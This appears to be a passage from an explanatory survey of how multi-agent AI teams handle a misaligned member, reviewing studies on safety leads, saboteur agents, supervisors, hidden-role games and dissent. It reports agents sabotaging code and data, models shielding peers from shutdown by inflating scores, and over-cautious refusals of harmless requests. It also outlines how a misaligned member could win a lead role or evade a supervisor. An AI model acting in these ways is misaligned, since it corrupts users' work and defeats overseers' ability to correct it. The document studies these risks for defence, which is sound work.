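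A safety score above the lone agent's is not necessarily better, because a classifier that treats all 100 patients catches every case of sepsis, but at four times the permitted cost. Nearly a third of all runs got a perfect safety score. The researchers partly allow for this by also comparing the teams with a lone agent whose prompt stresses safety. But a higher safety score could mean that a team has regained its judgement or only that it has become more willing to treat everybody. A better task would have at least one solution that meets both goals, so that excessive caution would also count as a failure.

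The remedies helped less on the recommender. The lone agent outscored the basic team by 12.4 points, averaged over the five models. The safety lead alone recovered 1.5 of those points, the document 5.3, and the two together 8.5. In the consultancy, the researchers tested an ethics lead with authority over the team and a position outside the normal chain of delegation. With Opus 4.1, teams with this lead received higher ethics scores than the lone agent, and adding the document raised their scores further.

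### If the lead is misaligned

All the agents in these teams were cooperative, so the experiments do not show what happens when the safety lead pursues another goal. A lead might notice an ordinary coder sabotaging its own module, but a misaligned lead can rewrite any module and then declare the system safe. Its colleagues might check even less than they did without a lead, because safety is now formally the lead's responsibility.

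If one of the eight coders were misaligned and the manager chose the lead at random, the misaligned coder would get the job one time in eight. It could improve those odds by volunteering or by building a record of good safety work. A misaligned manager would be worse, since it both appoints the lead and writes the specification.

Appointing two leads would make it harder for one of them to approve something dangerous, but each might then rely on the other to check, which is the problem the role was meant to solve. Giving each lead different tests to run would reduce that risk. To find out how much a team depends on its lead, a researcher could secretly instruct the lead in some teams and an ordinary coder in others to favour cost over safety, then compare how many sepsis cases the two groups of teams miss.

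## Detecting and excluding a misaligned member

A team with a misaligned safety lead could protect itself by replacing the lead. The other members would first have to notice a suspect contribution, work out which member was responsible and decide what to do, without punishing a member that disagrees for good reasons. Byzantine-resilient aggregation limits a misaligned member's effect without identifying the member, which can therefore keep arguing in the discussion.

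### What a good detector does to a group of ten

Suppose a group has ten members, one of them misaligned, and a detector catches 90% of misaligned members and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones. On average it flags 0.9 misaligned members and $9 \times 0.1 = 0.9$ aligned ones, so half of the members the group excludes are aligned. The chance that it flags at least one aligned member is $1 - 0.9^9$, or 61%.

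Many groups will contain no misaligned member, which makes the proportion worse. The table shows this case and the effect of excluding a member only when two independent tests flag it.

| | Misaligned members flagged per group | Aligned members flagged per group | Share of flagged members that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group has one misaligned member | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| One group in ten has one | 0.09 | 0.99 | 92% |
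| Every group has one, two tests must agree | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

A second test helps a lot here, but it would help less if both tests ran on copies of one model.

If a flagged member has a 50% chance of being misaligned, excluding it is worthwhile when keeping a misaligned member would do more harm than losing an aligned one. Losing a random aligned member may do little harm when eight others can do its work. But wrong flags are unlikely to be random. Detectors react to unusual behaviour, and an aligned member behaves unusually when it is the only one that has spotted a danger.

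### Noticing a problem and explaining it

Agents are fairly good at noticing that a teammate is causing trouble. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, had teams of four GPT-5.4-mini agents chat while making soup in a three-minute cooking game. In three quarters of the 720 episodes, one agent had secret instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. It promised one thing and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left half-finished ingredients on out-of-the-way tables.

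For each kind of misbehaviour, teammates sent a correction to the misaligned cook in at least 88% of episodes. They would also correct an honest cook who made mistakes, so this figure doesn't show that they suspected a hidden goal.

Teams recovered best when a single message both named the misaligned agent and described what was wrong. They sent such a message in 61% of episodes with an agent that broke promises, but in only 31% with an agent that misplaced ingredients, even though they named that agent most often. The damage from misplaced ingredients appeared several steps later, so teammates saw that ingredients were missing and kept repeating the same order. The link between these messages and recovery is a correlation across three kinds of misbehaviour, and the kind that was easiest to explain may also have been the easiest to repair.

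No team could remove the misaligned member or change its behaviour. When that member was the promise-breaker, almost half of the corrections consisted of a teammate saying it would do the job itself.

A misaligned member is harder to trace in a discussion, because the members it has persuaded repeat its case in their own words. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a defence that watches for aligned agents that suddenly start to look compromised, then flags the most suspicious agent they have been in contact with. This method might wrongly flag an aligned member that changes others' minds with a good argument.

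### Hidden goals in Werewolf

Games with hidden roles test whether agents can recognise a teammate with a different goal. In Werewolf, two of the eight players are Werewolves, who secretly eliminate a player each night. The other six players, the villagers, try to vote the Werewolves out by day. Each night, one villager, the Seer, learns a player's role, and another, the Doctor, protects a player.

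Fauchard and colleagues found that the village won about 71% of games when every player pursued its own team's goal. A village member that pursued only its own survival lowered the win rate by about 14 percentage points on average, though most of the individual drops were not statistically significant with 30 games per condition. With Qwen 3.5, for example, a self-interested Doctor protected itself 38% of the time, up from 6%. A Seer that tried to make its own side lose did the most damage, lowering the win rate by up to 57 points, because the other players relied on its reported findings.

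The other players hardly ever noticed a misaligned player. Twice a day, the researchers explained that a player might be secretly working against its own team or only for itself, and asked each player to name any such player. More than 90% of the time, the aligned players answered that there was nobody. The question was hard because they also had to distinguish such a player from an ordinary Werewolf. But these agents already expected deception, and a team at work would normally have less reason to look for it.

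Saboteurs' votes changed much more than their public statements did, but the game kept votes secret. Making votes public would give a group better evidence about its members, but it would also increase conformity, since several models follow their colleagues more often when their votes are shown with their names. A group could avoid the added conformity by showing individual votes only to a supervisor that takes no part in the discussion.

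### Confronting a saboteur

*How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a small 2026 experiment on what a team does after it notices a misaligned member. Six agents running on GPT-5.1-codex-mini carried out a study of random networks and wrote a report for publication. One agent coordinated the work and randomly assigned the others their roles: an auditor, three agents that ran simulations, and an analyst. In six of the eleven runs, one agent had a private briefing that presented five distortions of the data and the report as scientific standards. The researcher disguised the instructions because the model refused direct instructions to commit fraud.

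Whenever a team detected corruption, it objected first, and what happened next depended largely on the saboteur's role. In one run where the saboteur ran simulations, the auditor found the problem by reading the saboteur's code before it had produced any results. The coordinator repeatedly demanded a correction, but the saboteur refused. The analyst eventually left out the saboteur's data, and the team submitted an incomplete study. In another run, the coordinator wrote a program that overwrote the saboteur's code whenever it changed, and the saboteur wrote one that altered everyone else's results.

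The teams did worse when the saboteur had more control over the final product. When the saboteur was the analyst, it divided every measurement by an irrelevant quantity. The auditor objected that nobody had documented this step, so the saboteur documented it, and the auditor approved the report. When the saboteur was the auditor, it rewrote its teammates' code at least six times, and the final data were corrupt.

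These teams noticed, confronted and worked around the saboteur, but none removed it. The researcher suggests testing coordinators that can reassign roles. There were six sabotage runs, all on one model, so each finding about a role rests on very few cases. The auditor's instructions may also explain why it focused more on documentation than on whether the step made sense.

The saboteur had instructions to distrust its teammates and hold its ground. According to those instructions, it was the only member defending proper standards against a team that wanted to abandon them. An aligned agent in that position would also refuse to comply, repeat itself and overrule its colleagues. The saboteur's teammates could distinguish it from such an agent only by checking whether the calculation was right.

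### Supervisors that disable suspects

Another approach is to give the job to a supervisor outside the group. Yang and colleagues first measured the effect of one malicious model joining five benign ones. On average, scores fell by 7.1% on reasoning tests and 7.9% on safety tests. The drop was largest, at 13.8%, in routing systems, where software picks one model to answer each question. If it picks the malicious model, no other member reads the answer before the user does.

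They then tried defences with and without a supervisor. Without one, the members of a debating group voted on which of them were suspicious and excluded those members, while routing systems sometimes used their second choice of model. With a supervisor, a separate model scored every member's first answer and disabled the lowest scorers. The supervisor was either a language model acting as a judge or a *reward model*, which developers train to rate answers.

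Groups with a supervisor recovered 96.8% of their initial performance on average, about 4.5 points more than groups without one. This percentage is the defended group's score divided by its score before the malicious model joined. On one safety test, for example, a routing system scored 56.8% at first, 36.8% with a malicious model, and 54.1% after a supervisor was added, a recovery of 95%.

An undefended group also scores high on this measure if the attack was mild. The published scores imply that undefended groups kept about 84% of their initial performance in the same tests, counting any score above the initial one as 100%. Supervisors therefore made up about four fifths of the loss. They did less well on CocoNot, which tests whether models decline requests they should decline. On that test, the defences recovered 89% on average and about 75% in the worst case.

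Some defended groups scored higher than they had before the attack. With the judge as supervisor, a group whose members gave each other feedback scored 88% on a programming test, up from 64% before the attack. This is probably because the supervisor could judge the quality of answers but not intentions, so it also disabled weak benign models. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding the same supervisor to the group without a malicious model. If that group's scores also rose, part of the apparent recovery would come from removing weak members.

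Judging the quality of answers is a reasonable way to catch models that consistently give bad ones, as these did. It would be much less effective against a misaligned member that answers well at first and promotes a harmful option only when the decision matters, because the supervisor scored only the answers that members gave before they began to work together.

A supervisor that is itself a language model might also refuse to exclude a peer. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted, without being asked, to save another model from being shut down, even when they recognised that it was uncooperative. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some inflated the scores of weak peers to keep them above the threshold for shutdown. This risk would probably be lower if the supervisor did not know which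 model wrote each answer or what would follow from a low score.

### What suspicion costs the honest members

A group can also tell all its members to watch for misbehaviour, but they may then cooperate less. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects on safety and cooperation in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one agent a malicious instruction, which could spread through ordinary messages until an agent made the laboratory's robot do something dangerous. To measure cooperation, the researchers separately sent agents odd but harmless requests.

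They compared two kinds of defence, a safety instruction in the system prompt and what they call a *vaccine*, a false memory of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. The remembered request was unrelated to the attack used in the test.

| Defence | Runs in which the attack failed | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
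| Instruction to act against them as well | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents safer but much less willing to do anything unusual. One version of GPT-4o accepted 92% of the harmless requests without the instructions, but only 17% when told to act against suspicious messages. The vaccines did not reduce acceptance of harmless requests, and the one that included warning others gave the best protection. This may be because an example shows an agent what a malicious request looks like, whereas a general warning makes it distrust anything unfamiliar.

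These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the results varied between them. With GPT-3.5, the instructions made successful attacks more common. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, so the vaccines may have drawbacks that the test did not detect.

Heo and colleagues found a similar drawback in actual teamwork. They gave some teams a stronger prompt that told agents to identify and confront whichever agent was causing a breakdown. The prompt raised output from 2.7 soups to 4.8 in teams with an agent that misplaced ingredients. It lowered output from 8.0 to 5.0 in teams with no misaligned member, because agents mistook ordinary delays for a teammate's failure and interrupted each other with accusations.

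If these were the only two kinds of team, the prompt would increase average output only if more than about 59% of teams contained such a saboteur. Each average covers only 30 episodes. The explanation is also incomplete, because teams with the promise-breaker made an average of 6.5 soups under the same prompt, more than teams with no misaligned member, although accusations should have interrupted both kinds of team equally.

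A group can limit the harm from false accusations by rewarding useful ones instead of asking for more. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes rewarding an agent for reporting a violation only if an overseer verifies the report. The agent would still lose nothing by accusing everyone in turn, so the group would also need to penalize reports that fail the check. Otherwise a misaligned member could use up the overseer's time, or get aligned members suspended while their cases are pending.

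### Why a lone defender looks like the deviant

A group usually identifies a deviant member by comparing it with the others, which works while most members are right. Once a misaligned member has persuaded most of the group, the comparison singles out whoever still defends the safe option. That member disagrees with the majority, won't change its answer and holds up the decision, which is also how a committed agent behaves. A detector that looks for stubbornness would therefore remove the members that could bring the group back to the safe option.

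In a group with no misaligned member, a lone dissenter is sometimes right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three agents from different developers debated 1,754 questions and ended up split two to one on 686. The dissenter was right on 175 of these, about a quarter, so a group that always dismissed the dissenter would have lost the right answer on those 175 questions.

A language model asked to read the debates and decide when to overrule the majority did more harm than good. A small statistical classifier did better. Of the changes it made between right and wrong answers, about 81% were from wrong to right. Its inputs included whether the dissenter kept its position throughout, whether it brought new arguments, and whether the majority was only repeating itself. But every agent in these debates was trying to answer correctly. A skilled misaligned member would also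 persist and produce new arguments, so the classifier might overrule the majority in its favour.

An agent that knows something it can't yet share is also likely to attract suspicion. In *WOLF*, another study of Werewolf (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), players suspected the honest Seer and Doctor more than they suspected the Werewolves, because the two often hedged or held information back. Suspicion of the Seer fell once it revealed what it had found. A security agent may attract suspicion in the same way if it insists on raising the alarm about a breach but can't say why because the evidence is confidential.

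Wrongly excluding a lone defender does more harm than removing one vote, because members that silently agree with it lose an ally that helped them resist the majority. The remaining members then look unanimous, and a person reviewing the decision would see no sign that anyone had objected.

A safer response is to suspend the disputed action and check the claim before judging the member. If a reviewer says that a command would delete live records, a fresh agent can look up which records it affects, without learning who raised the objection or how many members disagreed. The group can do this on much weaker suspicion than exclusion would require, because an unnecessary check wastes only a little time. If the dispute is about whether the records' owner approved the deletion, someone has to ask the owner.
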